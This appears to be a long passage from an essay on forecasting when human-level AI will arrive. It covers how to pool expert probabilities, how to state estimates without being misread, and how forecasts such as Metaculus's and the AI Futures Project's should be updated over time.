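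Deference can also distort the estimates that people publish. Suppose one forecaster's independent estimate is 90% and another's is 30%. The first publishes 90%, but the second defers halfway to the first and publishes 60%. A reader who averages the published estimates gets 75%, although the independent estimates average 60%. Forecasters could avoid this by publishing both their independent estimate and the one they would act on.

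A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much shared sources matter. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then averaging n experts is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The 2026 panel has 339 experts. If ρ is 0.2, they are worth about five independent experts, and if it is 0.5, about two. Nobody has measured ρ for this question, but it is unlikely to be close to zero. A forecaster who had reached 30% entirely on her own, and thought herself as good as a typical panelist, should then move to about 72% in the first case and 63% in the second, taking the panel's 80% as its average. If all 339 were independent, she should go almost the whole way to 80%. (She has probably read the same papers as the panel, though, in which case her own estimate isn't independent either.)

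Because experts share sources, they could all be wrong in the same way, so the spread of their opinions may understate the real uncertainty. This supports Ord's advice, but it doesn't show whether their dates are too early or too late. Self-selection, which already affected the older predictions, is more likely to bias estimates in one direction. It probably makes the best-known forecasters lean early, which is a reason to give broad surveys more weight than those forecasters.

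### Two ways to pool

*Pooling* means combining several people's probabilities into one by a formula. Take four forecasters who give human-level AI by 2100 credences of 20%, 50%, 80% and 99%. The simplest formula is the average:

(20% + 50% + 80% + 99%) ÷ 4 ≈ 62%

Another common method converts each probability into odds, by dividing it by the probability that the event won't happen. The four sets of odds are 0.25, 1, 4 and 99. The *geometric mean of odds* multiplies them together and takes the fourth root:

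(0.25 × 1 × 4 × 99)^(1/4) ≈ 3.15

Odds of 3.15 to 1 are a probability of about 76%.

The 20% and the 80% balance each other under both methods, so the whole difference comes from the forecaster who says 99%. In the average, her forecast is 49 points above an even chance. On the odds scale, it is 99 to 1 in favor of arrival, a much bolder claim than 80%, which is 4 to 1. The table shows what happens if only her answer changes.

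| Her credence | Average of the four | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 63% |
| 99% | 62% | 76% |
| 99.9% | 62% | 85% |
| 99.99% | 62% | 91% |

If she said 100%, the geometric method would give 100% whatever the others said, unless one of them said 0%, which would make the result undefined.

Averaging the probabilities makes sense if you think one of the four has the right model of AI progress but have no idea which. The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense if all four are reading the same evidence with some error, and the difference between 99% and 99.9% tells you something about how strong that evidence is. With the geometric mean, a discovery that multiplies everyone's odds by four also multiplies the pooled odds by four, so you get the same result whether you pool before or after taking the discovery into account.

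For 2100, the average is probably safer. Nobody has shown that they can tell a 99% chance from a 99.9% chance of an event 74 years away, and a pooled estimate shouldn't rise by nine points because one person moved from the first to the second. But averaging can give an outlier too much influence. If three forecasters have excellent grounds for saying 1% and the fourth says 99%, the average is still above 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%.

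Averaging probabilities also works better for whole timelines. Ines gives 50% to arrival by 2040 and 30% to arrival between 2041 and 2100, while Karl gives 5% and 75%. Averaging produces 27.5% and 52.5%, which add up to the 80% they both give for the century. Taking the geometric mean of odds for each period separately produces about 19% and 53%, which add up to only 72%.

### When to push the result further from 50%

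*Extremising* means moving a pooled probability further from 50%. This is sometimes right because people with different evidence should be more confident together than any of them is alone. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that is four times as likely if human-level AI is coming by 2100 as if it isn't. Each now estimates 80%. Someone who knew both pieces would have odds of 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is about 94%. If both forecasters had found the same evidence, the right estimate would still be 80%.

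A common way to extremise is to raise the pooled odds to a power:

extremised odds = (geometric mean of odds)ᵃ

If *a* is 1, the four forecasters' estimate stays at 76%. It rises to 91% if *a* is 2 and 99% if *a* is 4. The 99% estimate would be right only if the four had started from even odds and shared no evidence. AI forecasters read the same benchmark results and reports, so *a* should usually be close to 1. An exception would be a group that combined METR's staff, who saw the evidence that Anthropic removed from the published assessment, with people who had other kinds of private evidence.

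The formula also assumes that everyone started at 50%. Suppose instead that two forecasters started from Davidson's 20% and each rose to 40% on separate evidence. Combining their evidence gives 64%. The formula, with a equal to 2, would push their shared 40% away from 50%, lowering it to 31%, even though both had found reasons to raise their estimates. Since people disagree about the starting probability for AI, extremising without asking them where they began is risky.

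### Why winning an argument rarely moves the number

It would be better to find out why people disagree than to take their disagreement as given and pool their estimates. Muehlhauser changed some people's minds on points such as how much past failed forecasts should count, or how to extrapolate from decades when the field had little money, but their estimates hardly moved. He suspected that these points had never produced their estimates, and that the estimates came partly from intuitions they couldn't put into words. He thought the same might be true of his own forecasts.

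The forecaster who reached 19% by combining several obstacles should raise her estimate if someone persuades her that a halt or collapse is only 10% likely, rather than 40%. Her new estimate should be 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.35, or about 28%. If she still says 19%, either her estimate never came from the multiplication or she has lowered another figure to compensate without saying so.

A more innocent explanation, though, is that the question they settled may not have mattered much to either side. Suppose a sceptic and an enthusiast both think it 50% likely that AI will be doing useful research without human direction by 2030. Here are the probabilities they give to human-level AI by 2100.

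| | Now | If it happens by 2030 | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Enthusiast | 85% | 90% | 80% |

If it happens and both respond as they said they would, the gap between them will shrink only from 55 points to 50, because most of their disagreement is about something else. To an observer, this would look just like the stubbornness Muehlhauser describes.

To tell these explanations apart, someone has to record the conditional estimates before the argument starts. Muehlhauser proposed a Delphi-style exercise, in which participants usually give anonymous estimates with reasons, read each other's and then revise. He wanted to include both people who had studied the question for years and AI scientists who had given very different answers in surveys but hadn't made it the focus of their careers. Mixing the two groups would also reduce the problem of shared sources.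 A long conversation like Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, in which Erdil and his former colleague Matthew Barnett compare their views, could help the organisers choose the questions.

Each participant would privately fill in one row of the table above for each of several questions that will have answers within a year or two. The organisers would check that each row is consistent, meaning that the "Now" figure is an average of the other two, weighted by how likely the participant thinks each outcome is. Half the participants would then debate the questions, while the other half would give new estimates after the same interval without debating, to show how much estimates drift without argument. Once the questions had answers, the organisers would compare each person's new estimate with the one she had said she would adopt.

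If people changed their estimates as they had said they would, the questions that shifted them most would be worth researching. If their estimates hardly changed, their stated reasons would be a poor guide to why they disagree, and a forecaster would have less reason to adjust her own estimate according to how many arguments each side can produce.

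## How to state an estimate so that it is not misread

A well-founded estimate can still mislead people if its author states it badly. A clear case is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI surpasses people in 2027. They wrote in the first footnote that their median dates for AGI were somewhat later, and that the story showed "something like our mode", meaning the most likely year. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

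Much of the coverage left this out. BBC World Service's *AI2027* (2025) described a paper "predicting" that AI would go rogue in 2027. Kanchwala (2025), in *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?*, told newspaper readers that the paper predicted the end of humanity by 2037.

The forecasters were partly to blame. They had put 2027 in the title, and Kokotajlo predicts AI "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so" in *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a New York Times column reprinted in The Star. His median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, but they decided that moving the story back a year would take too long and change little.

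In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his forecast back. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that several of them had compared his old most likely year with a different kind of figure from a new model. His median had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. Comparing the old most likely year with the new median adds another year to the apparent change.

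Some papers also credited Kokotajlo with a date that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's inputs. That date wasn't strictly a median either, because the website had calculated it by setting every input to its median value. Suppose AGI needs two independent inventions, each with an even chance of being ready by 2030. Setting both to their medians gives 2030, but the chance that both are ready by then is 25%.

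The forecasters admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians or new mode prominently. In the comments on that post, they said they had emailed every outlet and only one had replied, denying any error. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), Lifland still said that people could debate whether "most likely" meant "the median or the mode or whatever".

### One distribution, several headlines

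Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution for when AI might match top human experts, which Ord reproduces in his essay for Forethought, shows how much that choice matters. Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues replaced it with a new forecast in November.

| Summary | Figure in early 2026 | Headline it invites | What the headline leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 2028 | "AI will match top experts in 2028" | A 73% chance that it wouldn't have happened by then |
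| Median | 2030 | "Four years to go" | A 10% chance within a year, and 10% after more than 25 years |
| 80% interval | 2027 to after 2050 | "Nobody has any idea" | An even chance by 2030 |

The peak also depends on how one divides up time. Ord divided the same distribution by American presidential terms and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The next term was the most likely even though the most likely year was in the current one, partly because the current term had less than three years left. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have ignored 65% of the probability.

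Ord thinks almost everyone would take "4 years" to mean "between 3 and 5 years". Academics may intend a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. Ord expects such complaints about *AI 2027*. In the November forecast, however, the forecasters do now expect automated AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, the press reports of 2025 will look prescient, even though they misdescribed what the forecasters believed then.

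### What readers hear in "likely"

Avoiding numbers makes misreading more likely. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official had understood something much lower. When Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

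Some institutions have since given such words fixed meanings. The table compares the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) scale with the one American intelligence agencies have used since 2015.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually or almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not; roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
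| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely; almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

A forecaster who gives human-level AI a 60% chance by 2100 would call it "likely" on the American scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. Her readers probably don't know either scale. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested the IPCC's terms on members of the public in 24 countries. People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they read "very likely" as less likely than it was meant to be. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their answers closer to the intended meaning.

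Statements by AI companies often combine several of these problems. Ord quotes Amodei saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely" to come in 2026 or 2027. A month later Amodei wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive "possibly" by then and "almost certainly" by 2030. On the American scale, "almost certainly" means at least 95%. "Possibly" isn't on either scale, and "most likely" could mean that the probability is above 50% or only that those years are more likely than any others.

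Readers can misunderstand numbers too. When Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant, a majority chose the standard meaning, that it rains on 30% of days with such a forecast, only in New York. Others thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. The panel's 23% for "rapid" AI progress caused the same kind of confusion. Forecasters can prevent both misreadings by stating exactly what the percentage refers to.

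Ranges are also ambiguous about which values are most likely. In *At Home on the Range?* (2015), Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory found that some people treat every value in a range as equally likely, while others assume the middle values are most likely, especially if the author adds a best estimate. Both readings would be wrong for Kokotajlo's distribution, because its median is 2030, nine years before the midpoint of its range from 2027 to 2051. A forecaster whose distribution has a long late tail should therefore give the median as well as the interval, and say that the probability is concentrated near the early end.

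Forecasters sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Admitting uncertainty reduced trust only a little, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words instead of a numerical range. Their examples were facts such as unemployment figures, though, and a forecast with a range of 25 years or more for the arrival of AI might reduce trust more.

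### What a usable statement contains

A clear estimate starts by defining the milestone, because readers otherwise supply their own definition. Even a forecast with a definition can be misread. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quoted one that defined AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance by 2027. The commenter replied that employment in those fields should then be collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered a bet at 3 to 1, the fair odds for a 25% chance. But the forecast was about what AI could do, and employers might take years to adopt it. The commenter also asked whether plumbing counts as knowledge work. A better definition would have listed the occupations and said that the forecast wasn't about employment.

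Giving several rough definitions does not make an estimate precise. Ord describes transformative AI through examples, such as AI that could take over the world or that makes half of all people permanently unemployable. A reader of Ord's essay objected that these examples are very different, and that people could argue for years about whether either had happened. A definition should also state how reliable the AI must be. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% chance of completing certain easily checked software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. At 90% reliability, it predicts a limit of more like hours or days.

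The statement also needs to include the estimate's conditions. The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the forecasters also want a pause. If governments and companies agree to one, a reader who remembers only "2027" will think the prediction failed, even though it assumed there would be no such pause.

A forecaster should give probabilities for at least three dates, to show whether they expect human-level AI soon, late or at some unknown time in between. In 2021, for example, Karnofsky gave figures for 2036, 2060 and 2100 in one sentence. The forecaster should also say how the remaining probability divides between "after 2100" and "never", because someone who thinks human-level AI is very difficult should respond to a breakthrough differently from someone who suspects it is impossible.

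Dating an estimate stops people from quoting it after its author has changed it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Naming the main evidence lets readers make some corrections themselves. METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest influence on the November forecast, so readers who distrust that report know to be wary of the forecast.

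Finally, a forecaster should say whether she reached her estimate independently or by deferring to other people, because a reader who pools published estimates may otherwise count the same opinion twice. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates how long AI will take to spread through the economy. Personal computers took about 20 years, and AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. Alexander settles on 10 years as a naive median that "won't make the smart experts shout at me too hard". Readers can see from this remark that the estimate isn't fully independent of what those experts think.

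Forecasters who use a model should state its output separately from their own estimate. When *AI 2027* came out, two versions of its timelines model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman programmer, but Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be wrong or incomplete. In January 2026, his estimate for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the newer model's estimate. His estimate for AI better than top experts at everything was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out AI's effect on hardware research and the wider economy. The AI Futures Project calls such adjusted figures "all-things-considered" forecasts. The label doesn't show how much of an adjustment comes from the forecaster's own reasoning and how much from other people's opinions, so it helps to state both.

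### How firmly the forecaster holds it

None of this shows how *resilient* the estimate is, meaning how little it would move with more evidence. A related problem is that an estimate can change without any new evidence. Muehlhauser admitted that his range of 10 to 120 years might be 15 to 90 on another day. Within a single discussion, a commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* claimed to be between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then corrected this after a closer look and conceded that the views in question "aren't that stable on reflection".

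A forecaster can easily test how stable an estimate is by writing it down, waiting a few weeks and making it again without looking at the first. The forecaster can then publish both answers. Some parts of a forecast may be steadier than others. On the simplest reading, Muehlhauser's two intervals imply similar chances by 2100, so his doubts about the interval need not have made him equally unsure about the chance by 2100.

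A forecaster's confidence is a poor measure of an estimate's resilience. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that their dates had hardly changed but that better evidence had left them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, they revised those dates sharply because of METR's report. Kokotajlo had given an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and now expected one in 2027.

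Naming a possible event and saying how one's estimate would change after it is more informative. Suppose two forecasters both give human-level AI an 80% chance by 2100, and both think it 50% likely that AI will be running its own research programmes by 2030. One would move to 82% if that happened and 78% if it didn't, while the other would move to 95% or 65%. The first forecaster's estimate is much more resilient to this evidence, though it might change a lot in response to something else, such as a treaty banning the research.

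The IPCC and the American intelligence agencies both report confidence separately from likelihood. The American rules forbid analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse them. Two likelihoods can be equal even when much more evidence supports one of them, as with the tossed and untossed coins earlier.

### Rewriting "AGI is decades away"

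A vague claim becomes testable once someone specifies what it leaves out. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines what would count as "powerful AI" in the company's forecast, then gives about a 6% chance that it will arrive by that date.

"AGI is decades away" needs the same treatment. It could mean that AGI is impossible before the 2040s, that the speaker's median is in the 2050s, or that she sees no sign of it yet. Here is what an invented forecaster might write instead:

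> As of December 5, 2026, I give AGI a 10% chance of existing by 2035, 25% by 2045, 50% by 2060 and 75% by 2100. I think there is a 15% chance that it arrives after 2100 and a 10% chance that it never does. I count AI as AGI if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. These figures allow for wars, collapses and bans. If I could rule those out, I would say 85% by 2100. I expect a long wait mainly because AI still does badly at research whose quality a computer can't check. My own estimate for 2100 was 65%, but the median expert on the 2026 panel said 80%, so I moved to 75% by giving the panel twice the weight I gave myself. I will raise the 75% to 87% if AI is choosing most research directions at a leading company by the end of 2030, which I think is 25% likely, and lower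 it to 71% otherwise.

Her numbers are consistent with each other. The two possible revisions average to her present estimate, since 0.25 × 87% + 0.75 × 71% = 75%. Her 85% also fits a 15% chance of a disruption that would cut the probability to 20%. Readers who think a ban is more likely than that can recalculate the total.

She still believes that AGI is probably decades away, but her original sentence left out the one-in-ten chance that it will arrive within about nine years. Reporters won't print the whole paragraph, so she should write the short version herself: "an even chance by 2060, one in ten by 2035, and one in four that it doesn't come this century."

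## How an estimate should change with time and evidence

An estimate for 2100 goes out of date as years pass without human-level AI, which rules out the earliest dates, and as people learn more about how hard the problem is. A forecaster has to allow for both effects, which can move the estimate in opposite directions.

### Updating a forecast from 2010

Suppose that in 2010 a forecaster gave human-level AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2040, a 40% chance of arriving from 2041 to 2100, and a 45% chance of arriving later or never. Her chance for the century was 55%, much like Chalmers's. Of the first 15 points, 3 were for dates before 2027. If we set aside the argument over whether AGI is already here, those 3 points are gone, and she has to scale the other 97 up to 100%:

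(12 + 40) ÷ 97 ≈ 54%

Her estimate fell by only about one point over all those years without arrival, because she had hardly expected it so soon. Someone who had given 60% to arrival before 2027 and 20% to the rest of the century would have lowered their estimate from 80% to 50%.

She also has to account for the progress in those years, when machines learned to hold conversations, write software and prove hard theorems. To apply Bayes' rule, she needs only the relative probability of that progress under each of her three hypotheses. She assumes it was six times as likely if human-level AI arrives by 2040 as if it arrives after 2100 or never, and three times as likely if it arrives from 2041 to 2100. Nobody has a way to measure these ratios.

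| Arrival | Credence in 2010 | Points left after 2026 | Assumed ratio | Points × ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 15% | 12 | 6 | 72 | 30% |
| 2041–2100 | 40% | 40 | 3 | 120 | 51% |
| Later or never | 45% | 45 | 1 | 45 | 19% |

Her estimate for the century is now 81%. The evidence alone would have raised it to 82%, and non-arrival lowers it by one point. With more cautious ratios of 3, 2 and 1, it would be 72%, or 74% from the evidence alone. With the earlier factor of 8, which treated all dates before 2100 alike, it would be 90%. So her estimate depends much more on how surprising she finds recent progress than on how long human-level machine intelligence has failed to arrive.

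### Which revisions a forecaster can see coming

If she spreads her 30% evenly over the years from 2027 to 2040, each year gets about 2.2%. She can therefore be almost 98% sure today that 2027 will end without human-level AI. If it does, and there is no other news, her 81% would fall to 80.6%.

A reasonable forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of her next revision, but the average revision she expects has to be zero. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2023 essay on AI risk, calls it a misconception that she can't predict the direction, though people often state this as a rule. If she expected a rise on average, she would already have grounds for a higher number. Here, the 2.2% chance that human-level AI arrives in 2027 and her estimate jumps to 100% exactly balances the likely small drop if it doesn't. The direction is unpredictable only when possible rises and falls are about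 the same size.

People can use this rule to find mistakes in their estimates. Suppose someone estimates a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2100, but thinks it 80% likely that AI will be running whole research projects by 2030, and would then raise her estimate to 75%. Her estimate today should be at least 0.8 × 75%, or 60%, even if she would lower it to zero otherwise.

Carlsmith caught himself doing something similar. A friend remarked that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulated worlds, and he agreed. Some months later, researchers put 25 artificial agents into a game like The Sims, and he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself, even though he had expected this kind of development.

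He also points out that the chance that a credence will ever grow to *x* times its present size can't be more than 1 in *x*. A sceptic who gives human-level AI a 5% chance by 2100 must therefore think there is at most a 1 in 16 chance that she will ever say 80%. Her 5% is too low if she can easily imagine discoveries that would raise her estimate to 80% and doesn't find them very unlikely.

A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that a forecaster is reacting too slowly. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median forecast for AGI went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and finally 2031 in April 2025. If each revision had been equally likely to move the date earlier or later, the chance of all five moving it earlier would have been 1 in 32.

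His notes suggest some reasons. In 2021 he was discounting short timelines because he thought people interested in AI were biased towards them, and in 2022 he found he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. He has forgotten exactly why he changed his estimate in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines. That might have been sensible deference or social pressure.

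A median estimate that keeps moving later is less suspicious than one that keeps moving earlier. If human-level AI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the median is always about 13.5 years away, so it moves a year later each year that AI doesn't arrive, even if nobody has made an error. Moving the median earlier requires new evidence each time that AI will arrive sooner than expected.

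### A test for changing one's mind too much

A forecaster can also react too strongly. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test for this that doesn't require knowing what she should have believed. It compares two quantities:

movement = the sum of the squared changes in her probability

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

If someone updates correctly, the total movement in their estimate should on average equal the fall in their uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the estimate, and uncertainty is the probability times one minus the probability. A person waiting to see whether two fair coins both land heads starts at 25%, where her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin is tails, she drops to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The two cases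 are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16.

The reason is short. If one revision takes her from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(2p − 1) × (p − q)

Since q must equal p on average, this averages zero. It is positive when people's estimates tend to drift back towards 50%, as they do if people overreact to each piece of news and then have to correct themselves.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than they should have. People who moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others, so this seems to be a lasting trait.

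The average may hide two opposite errors. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Anyone who follows AI closely gets a great deal of weak evidence, such as weekly benchmark scores.

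It would be hard to show with this test that a single AI forecaster updates badly. If our forecaster had gone from 55% to 20%, then to 90%, and then to 81%, her movement would be 0.62, more than six times the fall in her uncertainty. But someone who starts at 50% needs a movement above 2.69 before the test can reject good updating with 95% confidence, which would take thirty swings of thirty points each.

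The test also works only for the probability of a fixed event, not for predicted dates, because nothing limits how far a reasonable person's expected date can move. The Metaculus question *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) is suitable. It stood at 96% in November 2025, so the expected movement from then until the question resolves is only 0.038, which a single fall to 76% would exceed.

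### Metaculus, from fifty years to five

Metaculus's best-known AI forecast is for the date when a single system can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on tests of knowledge and reasoning (Barnett, 2020, *When will the first general AI system be devised*). The 2020 figure below comes from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, and the 2022 and 2023 figures come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The other figures come from the Metaculus question itself.

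| Forecast made in | Median date | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | About 50 years |
| 2022 | Mid-2057 | About 35 years |
| 2023 | October 2031 | About 8 years |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | About 5 years |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 years |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 | About 3 years |

More than half of the drop from fifty years to five happened in about a year, between 2022 and 2023, when language models improved dramatically, although people often describe the drop as steady. It doesn't look like an overreaction, because the forecasters haven't reversed it. The median is between 2030 and 2033 in every later row.

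The jump looks more like delayed learning. In a 2023 forum discussion, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one participant noted that the median had drifted later throughout 2021, even though research that year kept showing that bigger models worked better. Some of the jump may also come from new forecasters. Metaculus's question about a weaker form of general AI had about 20 forecasters in 2020 and 747 in 2023.

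Others in that discussion tried to extrapolate the revisions. The predicted date had been getting 5.5 years earlier each year, and if that continued, it would match the current date on October 9, 2025. A line through only the data since 2022 gave October 31, 2023. Both dates passed without AGI. This is unsurprising, because forecasters who believed in such a trend should have moved their predictions to its end point at once.

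The forecast has changed even though its median has returned to April 2030. In early 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of arrival by October 2026 and a 75% chance by April 2038. Someone who had since learned only that the first date had passed without arrival would remove that 25% and take the middle of what was left, which was the 62.5% point of the old forecast. That point falls roughly halfway between 2030 and 2038, so her median should now be about 2034. The current Metaculus median is April 15, 2030, so other evidence has moved the forecast about four years earlier than it would otherwise be.

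Part of the forecast's temporary move to 2033 was the automatic effect of time passing, rather than a reaction to slow progress in 2025. The three-year shift was also small for a forecast whose middle 50% range spanned more than eleven years, so it probably means little.

### The AI Futures Project's round trip

Kokotajlo and Lifland have explained their revisions in more detail than Metaculus's users, so we can judge the reasons as well as the numbers. The table gives their medians for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

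| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | 35–65% before 2028 |

Kokotajlo first moved his estimate later because Lifland and a colleague convinced him with an argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. He suspected that he was receptive to it because the training of large models seemed to have slowed. By November 2025, he could also see that events were unfolding more slowly than *AI 2027* had described. In July 2025, Lifland moved his estimate later because of corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He moved it later again in November because of early results from a new model. These were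 reasonable responses at the time, although the corrections to the group's model were not new evidence about AI.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts earlier by about a year and a half. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons, including that newly tested models had stayed on METR's faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. This looks like learning, because a measured quantity had grown faster than they had assumed.

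Another of Kokotajlo's changes is less well justified. He lowered the time horizon that he thinks an Automated Coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. Forecasters can learn from using a model that they had set the bar too high, but excitement also distorts this kind of judgement most.

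In August, Kokotajlo grew more confident because three ways of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive gave similar dates. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and Lifland and colleagues admitted that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". Their forecasts also began to assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which some of them had not assumed before. This new condition may explain some of the apparent shortening of their timelines since April.

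The November revision is the hardest to judge. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that their own model's predictions were far from what METR reported. An error that large should change a forecast a lot, and it should also make people trust the model less. If METR's estimate of a doubled pace holds up, the group learned quickly from strong evidence, which most people fail to do. But if the true figure is nearer 1.3 times, they shifted their forecast by several years because of one partly redacted report.

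Kokotajlo's forecast moved from 2027 to 2030 and then most of the way back. One reversal isn't enough to tell whether he overreacted and then corrected himself, or whether the news really was disappointing in 2025 and impressive in 2026.

These swings moved the near dates much more than they needed to move the probability for 2100. But Lifland's view of the century has changed since 2021, when he roughly shared Karnofsky's estimate of two thirds by 2100. By August 2026 he gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by 2070. If he thinks human-level AI would follow within thirty years, his odds of human-level AI by 2100 have risen about 4.5-fold. The ratios assumed for the forecaster of 2010 raised her odds about 3.7-fold.

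### Naming the evidence in advance

Deciding beforehand what would count as evidence makes it easier to change an estimate by the right amount. MIRI relays advice from the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock that scenarios should include "clear diagnostic signposts". Tetlock also suggests that opponents agree in advance how much belief change each would "owe" the other after a given result. Otherwise, people tend to reinterpret their earlier claims as milder than they were.

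Here are signposts for two invented forecasters. Each gives the probability of the observation under her three hypotheses, and Bayes' rule does the rest.

| | Believer in near arrival | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Credences now | 50% by 2030; 42% from 2031 to 2100; 8% later or never | 3% by 2035; 17% from 2036 to 2100; 80% later or never |
| Observation that would count against her | At the end of 2028, people still choose most research directions at every leading AI company | By the end of 2028, reviewers who don't know the authors accept at least half of 20 papers by AI agents on open-ended questions |
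| Its probability under each hypothesis | 10%; 60%; 80% | 90%; 50%; 10% |
| Chance by 2100 now | 92% | 20% |
| If it happens | 83% | 58% |
| If it doesn't | 97% | 11% |

The believer's chance of arrival by 2030 would fall from 50% to 14%, but she would still put the chance of arrival this century at 83%. The sceptic's signpost is a larger version, with stricter blinding, of the test by Kirgis and colleagues, in which reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. If the agents passed, her estimate would almost triple, so she can't dismiss the result as just another benchmark. Each forecaster has to choose her own signposts because, as Epoch AI notes, a high benchmark score needn't change the estimate of someone who distrusts benchmarks.

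Some forecasters describe near-term results that can be used to check their forecasts. Redwood Research doubted Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 and described what it expected by then instead. It thought AI would perhaps double the speed of research engineering and would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. If AI is doing far more than that next spring, Redwood's forecaster should revise the forecast toward Anthropic's.

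According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. In April 2026, Mythos Preview managed about three hours at that reliability, about 1.4 doublings short of eight. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach eight hours by autumn 2026. Experts whose dates for AGI relied on the 2030 forecast should now bring them forward.

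Sceptics write down such predictions less often. One who did, in a 2023 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, predicted no AGI within ten years and a bubble that would burst or fade once people saw that deep learning fails without enormous datasets. Only the first prediction has a deadline, so the second can't be proved wrong however much the industry grows.

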